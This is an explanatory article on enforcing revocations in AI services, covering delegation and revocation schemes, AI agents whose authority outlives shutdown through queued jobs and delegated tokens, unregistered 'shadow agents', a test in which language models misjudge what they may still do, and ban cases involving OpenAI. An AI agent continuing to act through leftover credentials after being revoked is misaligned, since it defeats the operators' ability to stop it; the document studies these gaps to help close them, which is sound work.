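# Keeping revocations in force in AI services: bans, keys, models and agents

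## What revoking access means and how a revocation fails

In computer security, a revocation is a decision to withdraw access, authority or availability granted earlier. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) services routinely make such decisions when they ban users, cancel credentials, switch off features, retire models and stop automated processes. Their customers do the same to their own staff and software. A revocation usually takes only a click or a command, but keeping it in force is harder, because the place where an administrator records it is seldom the place where a computer accepts or refuses a request, and because people and programs can later restore what the administrator revoked.

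Revocation applies to five kinds of thing: user accounts, credentials (keys and tokens), capabilities, model versions and running agents. A *user account* ties a person or an organisation to a login and a history of use, and revoking it means a ban or a suspension. An *API key* is a secret string that a customer's program sends with each request to the AI company's application programming interface (API). Anyone who has the key can use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server receiving a key cannot distinguish the program that should hold it from one that an intruder has taken over. A *token* does a similar job for a shorter time or a narrower purpose, such as sending mail on one person's behalf.

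A *capability* is something that a user or a model can do through the service, such as searching the web or writing to a database. A company can withdraw one by switching off a permission or by retraining a model so that it loses the skill. A *model version* is one trained model, offered under a name that customers' programs use to request it. The company withdraws it by no longer answering requests for that name. A *running agent* is a program in which a model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It sometimes runs for days and often has its own credentials. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording an agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that nobody confuses revoking it with deleting it and loses the record of what it did.

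### From the user to the tool

Suppose a travel agency employee asks the agency's AI assistant to send an itinerary to a client. The agency's server checks the employee's login, then forwards the text to the AI company with the agency's API key and the name of a model. A gateway at the AI company checks that the key is valid, that the account behind it is in good standing and that the model is still available. The model processes the text and returns a structured proposal to call the mail tool with a specific recipient and attachment. The agency's software decides whether to run the call. It may pass the job to a second, specialised agent, which presents a token to the mail provider. The mail provider checks the token and sends the message.

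Each of these checks is an *enforcement point*, a place where a computer accepts or refuses a request. The revocation is stored elsewhere, typically in a database row that an administrator changes through a console. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for enforcement in an agent system, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the action, and find a trade-off. A guard near the model has information about the task, but a tool call that takes another route bypasses it. A check at the mail provider is much harder to bypass, but the provider can often tell only who holds the token.

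That trade-off is one reason the record and the enforcement can disagree. If the agency dismisses the employee and disables the login, the mail provider isn't told. A job that the employee started an hour earlier may still be waiting in a queue. Its message will go out because the revocation is recorded against the employee, but the last check looks at the job's token, which is still valid.

A revocation can also fail temporarily because enforcement points rely on copies of earlier access decisions. Asking a central database about every request takes time, so enforcement points often keep recent answers in local memory or accept a signed token until it expires. The *propagation delay* is the time between recording a revocation and the last enforcement point applying it. Testers have measured this delay on deleted Google API keys.

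Authority also spreads before anyone revokes it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word *carrier* for anything through which an agent's authority can outlive the process that started it: a queued job, a timer, a reservation, a credential that the agent passed to a helper. They describe a shutdown in which the person in charge receives three reassuring signals. The task endpoint has accepted the cancellation, the initial token no longer works, and the local process has exited. But a queue elsewhere accepted a message before any of this happened, and a remote worker can still use it to complete a reservation. All three signals are correct. None of them covers the message. (Zhu and Wang's own remedy relies on epochs, counters that only rise, and fences, checks at the enforcement point that refuse authority from an outdated epoch.)

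### Late, incomplete, avoided, reversed

Revocations go wrong in four ways, each with an invented example here:

- Late: an administrator deletes a leaked key at noon, and some servers accept it until twenty past.
- Incomplete: a company suspends an agent but not the helper to which the agent had already given a token.
- Avoided through a new identity: a banned user signs up again with another email address.
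- Reversed: a support worker clearing a backlog of appeals reinstates an account that should have stayed closed.

A late revocation and an incomplete one look the same from outside, since in both cases a request succeeds that should have failed, but waiting fixes only the late one.

Incompleteness also has an exact definition. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw every grant as an arrow from the agent or person who gave it to the agent who received it. Write reach(G) for everyone in the graph G whom an unbroken chain of arrows connects to an original owner. If someone withdraws the single grant *e*, the agents who ought to lose authority are

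reach(G) − reach(G without *e*),

that is, those who had a chain before and have none after. Any agent in that set who stays active is a case of under-revocation, which Liu and colleagues class as a security failure. Any agent outside the set who gets cut off is a case of over-revocation, and a legitimate process stops working. The formula assumes that one valid chain is sufficient. Where a permission needs two signatures, the set has to be worked out differently.

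Liu and colleagues give an example of under-revocation in which agent A authorises agent C, and C authorises agent D, which another organisation runs. When A withdraws its grant, D should lose its authority too, because all of it came through C. But a clean-up that covers only A's own registry finds C and misses D. The opposite error is to cut off C and everything below it without checking whether somebody else had also authorised them. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a software framework for building agents. In 13 of them, some agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8 the shared authority crossed organisations. Twenty-five is too few to give a rate for agent systems in general, but the result suggests that agents with several grantors are not rare.

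A banned user can return under a new identity even if every check works as designed. The ban attaches to an identifier, and the new account has a different one, so no enforcement point has anything to match. Software can avoid revocation in the same way. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", unregistered automated workflows that run on shared keys or on a person's own permissions. The services they call may receive only a generic key, which doesn't identify a particular agent to revoke.

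A reversal can be correct, because the revocation may have been a mistake. Suppose an automated filter bans a nurse for asking about overdoses, and a reviewer reads the conversation and reinstates the account. That is a *restoration*, a deliberate decision to lift a revocation. A *mistaken reversal* is a return of access that nobody entitled to decide intended, or that somebody approved based on a wrong or incomplete understanding of the case. The support worker in the list above may be entitled to reinstate accounts, but the reversal is still mistaken if the appeal form left out the reason for the ban. A return of access is usually also a mistaken reversal when it happens because software puts back an old setting. The end of a thirty-day suspension on the thirtieth day is not, since the person who imposed it chose the date.

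A *durable revocation* stays in force until someone entitled to lift it deliberately does so. It need not be permanent. Making every ban irreversible would prevent mistaken reversals, but it would also leave the nurse locked out.

### The Hagström classification

Whether a revocation is incomplete depends on how far it should have reached, and people who revoke things differ on this for good reasons. *Revocations*, a 2001 Computer Security Foundations Workshop paper by Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, classifies the possibilities along three dimensions drawn from methods already used in database systems. Each dimension has two options, which gives eight kinds of revocation.

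*Propagation* is how far a revocation extends down the chain of grants. A local revocation affects only the direct recipient, while a global one also affects everyone whom the recipient authorised in turn. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, illustrate the choice with two employees. One is moving to another post, and the colleagues she authorised should keep their access. The other has abused his permission, and it makes sense to remove the permissions he granted as well. In a local deletion, if the recipient has no other source of authority, the system removes the grants that the recipient made and reissues them in the revoker's name, so that the colleagues' permissions still come from somebody with the right to give them. A global deletion removes every grant down the chain made by someone who has just lost the right to make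 it, and reissues none of them.

*Dominance* determines whether a revocation also removes grants of the same permission that other people made to the same recipient. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place. A strong one removes them if the people who made them depend on the revoker for their own authority. Grants remain if the grantor's authority can be traced to the owner without going through the revoker. Aucher, Barker and colleagues include this condition in their formal version of the scheme in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*.

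*Resilience* concerns whether a revocation holds against later grants. The revoker can delete the grant, or leave it in place and add a *deny record*, a stored statement that the access is forbidden. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues explain in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that another person can undo the effect of a deletion by issuing a similar grant, while a deny record overrules both old and new grants until somebody lifts it.

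The classification covers two of the four failures: propagation and dominance determine whether a revocation is complete, and resilience determines whether a later grant can reverse it. It does not cover lateness or new identities, because it describes changes to one shared record of authorisations and relies on everyone's identity being known. Neither assumption is safe in the travel agency's chain of servers.

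Cramer and Casini later criticized the scheme itself. They argue in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that a weak resilient revocation is a contradiction, because "weak" means leaving other people's grants alone and "resilient" means overruling them. Hagström and colleagues had defended the combination as useful for temporary blocks.

Cramer and Casini also show that the result of a strong global deletion can depend on which of two actions arrives first. For example, user A has authorised both B and C, and deletes B's permission at about the same moment as B passes it on to C. C is unaffected if the deletion arrives first, but if B's grant arrives first, C loses all access, including what A had given directly.

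In another of Cramer and Casini's examples, A authorises B and gives C the power to make strong revocations. C deletes B's permission. Later, A decides that C was not fit to have that power and takes it away. B still remains locked out until someone thinks to issue a new grant, because the deletion left nothing to undo. Cramer and Casini therefore use only deny records for strong revocations, and let a denial lapse when its author loses the power to issue it.

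### Two administrators, one agent and a nightly job

A small example shows the choice between deleting and denying. The owner of a customer database lets two administrators, Ana and Ben, grant permissions. Each gives a reporting agent permission to export customer records. Ana then discovers that the agent has been sending exports to the wrong address, and withdraws the permission.

Suppose Ana deletes her grant. The agent keeps exporting because Ben's grant still stands. This is correct under Liu and colleagues' formula, since no agent has lost its last chain to the owner. The revocation worked if Ana only wanted to stop vouching for the agent, but it is incomplete if she wanted the exports to stop.

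A page listing current permissions would not have warned Ana, because it shows "export: allowed" whether the agent holds one grant or two. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with N people or agents below the owner, at least 2 to the power N(N−1)/2 different sets of grants result in the same current record of who can reach whom but in different records after some later series of revocations. For ten people or agents, that is about 35 trillion sets.

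They also tested language models on pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same revocation but opposite right answers. Four open-weight models that received only a short extract of the event history got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When they also received a trusted allow-or-deny decision, they got 15 or 16 right. Much of the failure came from missing information (in a related test, the extracts for both halves of a pair were identical), but models also answered wrongly from memories that contained everything necessary. An agent's own judgment of what it may still do is therefore a poor way to enforce a revocation.

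Ana now asks Ben to delete the second grant, and the exports stop. If the two withdrawals had arrived in one batch, a system that worked out the effect of each separately would have revoked nothing, because neither withdrawal alone removes the agent's last chain. Liu and colleagues use this arrangement to show that the effects of several revocations have to be calculated together.

Then the nightly job runs. It compares the live permissions with the *desired state*, a file that lists the permissions each agent should have, and issues any that are missing. It does this through a service account that the owner set up. The file still lists the export permission, which two people deliberately deleted from the live system. There, a deleted grant looks the same as one that nobody has made yet, so the job issues the permission again and the agent is exporting again by morning.

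If Ana had instead added a deny record, the result would depend on how the system resolves a conflict between a grant and a denial. Cramer and colleagues' NP-completeness paper lists several rules for this from the literature. The table shows the agent's access at each of the same three steps.

| Ana's method | After Ana acts | After Ben deletes the other grant | After the nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
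| Deletes the grant | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Adds a deny record; denials always prevail | refused | refused | refused |
| Adds a deny record; the newest entry prevails | refused | refused | allowed |
| Adds a deny record; it blocks only Ana's own grants | allowed | refused | allowed |

The agent stays out until morning in only one row of the table. Under the newest-entry rule, the deny record lasts no longer than a deletion would, because the job's grant is always newer. The last row uses the rule that Cramer and colleagues adopted in their 2014 model. Under that rule, a denial switches off the denier's own grant to the recipient and any grants further down the chain that depended on it, but leaves other people's grants to the same recipient active. Another rule ranks people by their place in the chain, so Ana's denial would defeat any grant from someone whose authority comes from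 Ana. Ben and the service account got their authority from the owner, so the result for the agent would be the same as in the last row.

The second row is not secure against every job either. A job that deletes entries missing from its file, as well as adding those the file lists, would remove the deny record itself. That would bring back more than one permission, because a denial leaves the old grants in storage, switched off. According to the 2014 paper, denials work this way so that an administrator can block someone for a while and then return to the earlier state without rebuilding it. Lifting the denial therefore revives Ana's original grant, Ben's if it is still there, and whatever the job issued in the meantime. An administrator who means to restore one permission has to check which other grants the denial was blocking.

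Deny records get harder to reason about as they multiply. Under the definitions of Hagström and colleagues, a system can admit someone even though every chain of grants leading to them passes through a person who has denied them access. Cramer and colleagues treat this as a security threat. They show that under a definition that prevents it, deciding whether somebody has access becomes NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large network of grants. The problem becomes manageable if the system caps the length of delegation chains, or if all authority is delegated through a strict tree. None of this matters with two administrators, but it starts to matter when agents appoint other agents. Surapani and colleagues observe that delegation among agents branches and merges instead of forming a simple chain.

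## A ChatGPT account restored the day after its ban was upheld

In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over a ban that it had upheld on appeal and then lifted the next day (*Doe v. OpenAI*). The banned user was her ex-boyfriend, who she says was using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI itself reopened his account, so he didn't need to create a second one or find a server that was slow to apply the ban. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to restore the account, but it does show what information would settle it.

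### August 2025

According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Edelson PC filed for Doe in San Francisco on 9 April, the user was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe ended their relationship, he had the model write dozens of mock-clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and business contacts. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her a score of 26%.

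On or about 28 August 2025, OpenAI emailed him that it was deactivating his access immediately. The only reason it gave was a policy category, "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI replied that its review might take some time, but it refused the appeal later the same day. It wrote, "After carefully reviewing your account, we are upholding our decision," and said it would consider no further appeals.

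On 29 August OpenAI emailed him again to say that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and that his access was restored. It apologised for any inconvenience but did not mention weapons.

OpenAI did not restore his paid Pro subscription immediately, so he wrote to its Trust and Safety team to demand it, along with a refund of sorts. In a follow-up, he linked to one of the reports on Doe, which included her full name. The team replied on 31 August, advising him to check that he was logged into the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem persisted. He answered that this was a matter of life or death, and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. OpenAI later restored the subscription too.

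### What Doe could and couldn't see

Doe knows about these emails because her ex-boyfriend blind-copied her on his correspondence with OpenAI. She had no direct access to his chat logs. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers say that OpenAI alone holds those logs and its internal messages about the flag and the reinstatement. Her claims about August are therefore much better supported where they rest on the emails than where they depend on the logs or internal messages.

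| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI deactivated the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" | OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI refused the appeal and closed the case | OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI restored access and called the deactivation incorrect | OpenAI's email |
| An automated system raised the flag | Inference: OpenAI wrote only that "we have identified ongoing activity" |
| A human on the safety team decided on the reversal | Inference: the email is signed "The OpenAI team" |
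| That person saw chats with violent titles and the names of targets | Inference, partly from a screenshot of late September |
| OpenAI did nothing about Doe's later report | She saw no action, but could not see inside the company |

The lawsuit relies most on its claim about the human reviewer, but the quoted emails don't support it. Doe says that the reviewer looked at an account containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" and decided that the ban was a "mistake". The reinstatement email doesn't contain the word "mistake". The titles come from a screenshot that the user sent Doe on about 25 September, four weeks after he regained access. Elsewhere in the complaint, Edelson PC uses them as evidence that he got worse after the reinstatement. The conversations may be older than the screenshot, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown that they existed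 on 29 August. News reports attribute the story of the human reviewer to the lawsuit, so they don't confirm it.

### From the November report to the court order

On 13 November the user sent OpenAI an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", alleging a century of wrongdoing in medical literature, and again copied Doe. Doe forwarded the email to OpenAI's Trust and Safety and support addresses. She identified the user as her ex-boyfriend and stalker, gave his name and email address, described the reports, and asked for a permanent ban. Someone at the support address replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it carefully, but she heard nothing more.

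Over the following weeks, according to the complaint, he left her threatening voicemails. He also had ChatGPT convert a message about her disappearance into Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. The state took too long to move him there from jail, and on 8 April the court ordered his release. It also dismissed the charges, according to Edelson PC.

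Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI agreed on 9 April to suspend it, after they had given notice of an emergency motion, and that the account was active and unrestricted until they intervened. Citing TechCrunch, The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected Doe's other requests, including that it tell her if he tried to regain access.

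In a public statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It did not explain the August flag or why it had withdrawn the ban.

Doe's lawyers argued that another suspension was worth little, since OpenAI had already reversed one. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Before the order, OpenAI could have restored the account whenever it liked.

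OpenAI objected that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate his right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, takes the objection seriously. A company may cut off a customer without raising a First Amendment problem, but a court order requiring it to do so may raise one, and this user was not a party to the case and had no hearing. The press does not appear to have reported the outcome of the May hearing.

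### What "incorrectly deactivated" could mean

The flag may have been wrong. The user's emails to OpenAI listed many files he had made with ChatGPT, with titles that mention aerosol mechanics, airway biology and fetal asphyxiation from maternal sleep apnea. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) built to detect content about chemical or biological weapons could plausibly flag such vocabulary, but this is a guess, since OpenAI has not said what set off the flag. The Volokh Conspiracy similarly suggests that "Fetal suffocation calculation" probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, not to a plan for violence.

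Edelson PC argues that the January arrest proved the August ban right. The arrest is evidence that the user was dangerous, but bomb threats and an assault charge months later are weak evidence of whether he was seeking mass casualty weapons in August. He could have been a threat to his ex-girlfriend even if the weapons flag was false.

So it matters which finding OpenAI withdrew. Its email is consistent with a reviewer concluding either that the chats had nothing to do with weapons or that they broke the rule but did not merit a ban. Doe's lawyers prefer the second reading because OpenAI never explicitly retracted the weapons finding. That is weak evidence, because a company that apologises for an incorrect ban would not necessarily add a separate retraction.

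If the weapons finding was false, lifting the ban was correct as far as weapons were concerned. But according to the complaint, OpenAI's policies also prohibited harassment and scoring individuals on their personal traits. A reviewer who checked only whether the flagged messages concerned weapons could correctly decide that they didn't and still reopen an account that should have stayed closed under another rule. That would be a mistaken reversal. If the reviewer checked the whole account and found no other violation, lifting the ban was a restoration, whatever the user did later.

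When OpenAI refused the appeal on 28 August, it told the user that it would not consider further appeals, but it could still reopen the case itself. It needs that power so that an engineer who discovers a faulty classifier can undo its bans without waiting for each user to complain. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who or what restored the account on 29 August. It may have been a senior reviewer with the full file, a colleague who hadn't seen the refusal, or a program correcting a batch of bad flags. Only the senior reviewer would clearly have weighed the reasons for the refusal.

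The people who dealt with the account afterwards also needed its history. Neither the login advice of 31 August nor the November reply to Doe, as quoted, shows any sign that its writer knew about the weapons flag. This is only weak evidence that they didn't know, since support staff often send standard replies and wouldn't disclose a flag to a third party anyway. But if the reinstatement had wiped the flag from the file, Doe's report would have looked like the first complaint against a clean account. A withdrawn flag is worth keeping if the reason for its withdrawal is recorded with it. Without that reason, the next reviewer may hold a false accusation against an innocent user.

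### Why users need a way to appeal

Very few users seek help with weapons, so even an accurate weapons classifier mostly flags people who don't. If 100 of a service's 10 million users want help with a weapon, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users will flag about 1,095 accounts. About 1,000 of those accounts, or 91%, belong to innocent users. Some of these users will be toxicologists or novelists, and they may lose paid access and months of work. An appeal lets them supply context that the classifier didn't have.

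AI companies rely on such classifiers. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that it detects violations with its own Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned for the purpose.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some online services to offer appeals. Under Article 20, a platform that suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must let the user complain electronically, free of charge, for at least six months. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the decision, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Either way, it must give the user reasons for its answer and tell them they may be able to settle the dispute out of court. Suitably qualified staff must supervise these decisions, so a platform may not leave them entirely to software. Someone who reported illegal content can use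 the same procedure to contest a decision not to act.

The refusal of 28 August, as Doe quotes it, would hardly count as a reasoned answer. But Article 20 does not require a second check before a platform lifts a ban, and it presses platforms to lift unjustified bans quickly. Doe herself would have gained more from European rules, because a service that receives a proper notice of illegal content must tell the sender what it decided.

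It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Article 20 covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a model does not obviously fit that definition. Anthropic states that only some aspects of its Claude.ai service fall within the Act. A European user with a banned chatbot account may therefore have to depend on whatever procedure the company offers.

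### Bans, appeals and overturned bans at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The latest update of its *System Trust and Reporting* (July 2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. The earlier numbers below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January version of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), except the number of appeals for late 2025, which comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's figure.

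| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of users who appealed hardly changed. Anthropic overturned 4.2% of appealed bans in late 2024 and 3.3% in late 2025, but 10.6% in the first half of 2026. Its detection may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The mix of cases may also have changed. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists both repeated violations of the usage policy and account creation from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, and the half-yearly totals don't separate the two. Mistakes about a user's country are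 probably easier to clear up than suspicions about weapons, so a larger share of location bans could have raised the overturn rate.

None of these percentages is an error rate. More than 96% of banned users in early 2026 did not appeal, but that doesn't mean the bans were right, since some users may have given up or opened a new account. When a ban is overturned, a reviewer has disagreed with the original decision, and the reviewer can be wrong.

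### How many correct bans a small error rate lifts

Suppose a company receives 400,000 appeals in half a year, about as many as Anthropic does, and 10% of the appealed bans were mistakes. Suppose also that its reviewers lift 90% of the mistaken bans and wrongly lift 2% of the correct ones.

| | Appeals | Lifted | Left in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bans | 40,000 | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct bans | 360,000 | 7,200 | 352,800 |
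| Total | 400,000 | 43,200 | 356,800 |

The reviewers uphold 98% of the correct bans but wrongly reinstate 7,200 users. One in six of the bans they lift was correct. Correct bans outnumber mistaken ones nine to one among the appeals, so even a small error rate on correct bans produces many wrong reversals.

The total of 43,200 is close to Anthropic's published 42,000, but that doesn't show the assumptions are right. If only 5% of the appealed bans were mistakes and reviewers wrongly lifted 6.6% of the correct ones, the total would be 43,080, and most of the users let back in would have been rightly banned. Published totals don't show which case is true. To find out, a company would have to have someone re-examine a random sample of decided appeals without knowing the first result.

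Repeated appeals increase the chance that a correct ban is lifted. If every review carried an independent 2% chance of wrongly lifting a correct ban, a user who could appeal five times would have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of getting back in. If 360,000 correctly banned users did this, about 34,600 would get back in, compared with 7,200 if each appealed once. This is a good reason for a company to refuse further appeals after the first, and for anyone who reopens a closed case to read the earlier refusal. The arithmetic assumes that reviewers err at random. If they all miss the same thing because the appeal form leaves it out, more reviews won't correct the mistake.

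Stricter reviewing also has a drawback, because it leaves more mistaken bans in place. Suppose the company tells its reviewers to lift a ban only when they are very sure, and this halves the wrongful lifts to 1% but cuts the share of mistaken bans they correct from 90% to 80%. The stricter rule keeps out another 3,600 users who deserved their bans, but it also leaves another 4,000 users locked out who were banned by mistake.

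Whether that is a good trade depends on what the bans were for. Most wrongly reinstated users might go back to sending spam. If one in 1,000 correctly banned users who appeal is a serious danger, there are 360 such users in the example, and reviewers with a 2% error rate let about seven of them back in. A company could require a second person's approval to lift bans only in the most serious categories, which would spare most other users the extra delay. In Doe's case, such a rule would have applied on 29 August because of the weapons flag. It would not have applied to an account banned only for harassment unless the company also counted stalking among the most serious categories.

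## The Tumbler Ridge ban and the second account

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI never lifted the ban, but she had a second account. CP24 reported that the company discovered it only after the police announced her name. Whether the ban held depends on whether it applied to the first account or to her.

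### What OpenAI has disclosed

On 26 February, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. She explained that an automated system had detected the first account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether its owner had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not tell the police, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for the failure to report it. OpenAI has since made its criteria for such reports more flexible, and it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026).

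O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI already had a system for identifying repeat violators, including people banned under its violent activities policy who try to open another account. She did not explain why it had missed this one. She promised that OpenAI would strengthen the system, prioritize finding the highest-risk offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.

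Little else about the second account is public. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, the police were analysing it in April, and its contents and dates were not known. O'Leary wrote only that the shooter "had used a second ChatGPT account". NPR's Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, cites OpenAI as saying that the shooter created it after losing the first.

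Which safeguard would have helped depends on when she opened the second account. If it already existed when the first was banned in June 2025, a check on new registrations could not have caught it, and whoever banned the first account would have had to search for others with the same owner. If she opened it later, the registration check either found no match or found one too weak to act on.

It is also unclear how her name led OpenAI to the account. In *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, Dupré infers that she had registered it under her real name. That is plausible, but investigators could also have used the name to find an email address or phone number and searched for that. Even if both accounts had the same name, that by itself would be poor evidence that they had the same owner, since many people share names.

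A message classifier can work without identifying the writer, so it could have flagged the second account if she used it as she had used the first. If she wrote about violence less openly there, a reviewer would probably have needed to know about the June 2025 ban to see any cause for concern.

### Closing an account, suspending it and banning a person

People use the word "ban" for three measures that commit a company to different things. When a company closes an account, it promises that the login will stop working. It may also refuse new registrations from the same email address, but it has promised nothing about other accounts the owner has or may open.

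A timed suspension blocks a login until a set time, then lets the user back in without a further decision. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced 24-hour suspensions for ChatGPT users who seek material that sexualises children, and permanent account removal for repeat offenders, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). The suspension works as a warning. To count a person's repeat offences across several accounts, OpenAI would have to know that the same person holds them.

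A ban on a person commits a service to refusing that person under any account, old or new. In the *Doe* case, Edelson PC asked the court to order OpenAI to block the user's account and ensure that he had not created new ones. OpenAI could block the existing account with a deny record, but it needed a way to recognise him to find any new ones.

OpenAI's wording blurs these differences. In June 2026, its help article *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?* listed both violence and failure to complete an identity check as grounds for deactivation, and said OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account that seems to have been hacked. Banning the owner of a hacked account from the service would be a mistake, because the owner is a victim. So would banning someone who missed an identity check and only needs to complete it. A support worker or a program therefore needs to know why an account is closed,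 and whether the decision also applies to its owner, before telling the owner how to return.

### The dispute over OpenAI's help pages

At the end of April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Bond reports that students, teachers and others present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. Their lead lawyer is Jay Edelson, whose firm also represents Jane Doe.

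The families argue that OpenAI never really banned the shooter. According to Dupré, they quote customer-service advice that a user could register again with the same email address 30 days after deletion, or immediately with a different one. They claim that the shooter "simply followed OpenAI's own instructions" and that the safeguards OpenAI described "did not exist".

OpenAI did publish advice of this kind. In June 2026 its help page *Can you reactivate my deleted account?* still offered both options, but to people who had deleted their own accounts. Mother Jones reports that the families attribute the advice to the article on deactivated accounts. The June 2026 version of that article doesn't include these steps, but OpenAI had edited it more than a month after the first lawsuits, so it doesn't show what the article said in 2025.

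Some evidence suggests that the advice to open a new account reached users whose accounts OpenAI had closed. These users see the same error message as people who deleted their own accounts, saying that their account "has been deleted or deactivated". The June page reproduced this message and told readers that it appeared because they had deleted their account, so a banned user who looked up the error could have found instructions for signing up again. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, a user reports that OpenAI's support bot kept replying with the new-account advice. Another forum member suspected that the bot had misunderstood the complaint. This is one user's report, but it suggests that careless automation could give the advice to banned users without anyone at OpenAI deciding to invite them back.

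The claim about waiting 30 days is weaker. In another help article, *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, OpenAI says an email address becomes available again only if the earlier account was "fully deleted (not deactivated)", so the address of a deactivated account stays blocked. The article doesn't rule out registering with a different address.

No public evidence shows that the shooter read any of these pages. People can open a second account without instructions, so the advice may have made no difference even if it was as careless as the families allege.

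OpenAI does not appear to have answered the allegation about its help pages directly. It declined to comment to Mother Jones on specific allegations and did not respond to Dupré's request for comment. It has argued in court that the cases belong in Canada, where most of the witnesses and evidence are, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

But by August 2026 OpenAI had rewritten its page on deleted accounts as *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*. OpenAI now asks readers to check whether they deleted the account themselves, and warns that waiting 30 days does not reactivate a deactivated account. The timing fits a response to the lawsuits, though the company may have had other reasons. In the September version, OpenAI still doesn't tell people banned for violence that they aren't allowed to open another account.

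The families' claim that no safeguards existed goes further than the evidence. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published four months before the shooting, OpenAI reported "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia, so it had recognised at least one banned operator on its return. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned a whole cluster of accounts after an investigation. However, a team that spends weeks investigating a propaganda network can find connections that an automatic check on each new account would miss. These cases show that OpenAI can link accounts, but not that it routinely did so for people banned over violence.

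### How services link accounts

A service can recognise a person only by comparing details of one account with details of another, and each kind of detail it compares reduces privacy and leads to some mistakes.

| Detail compared | What the service has to collect or keep | Whom it may block by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Addresses of banned users, long after their accounts close | Colleagues of a banned user, if the service blocks a whole company's addresses |
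| Phone number | A number that often leads to a named person | Relatives who share a phone; the next owner of the number |
| Payment card | Billing details, or a code computed from them | Anyone whose parent, partner or employer pays with the same card |
| Device | Technical details of the user's computer or phone, which can also serve to track people | Other users of a family, school or library computer |
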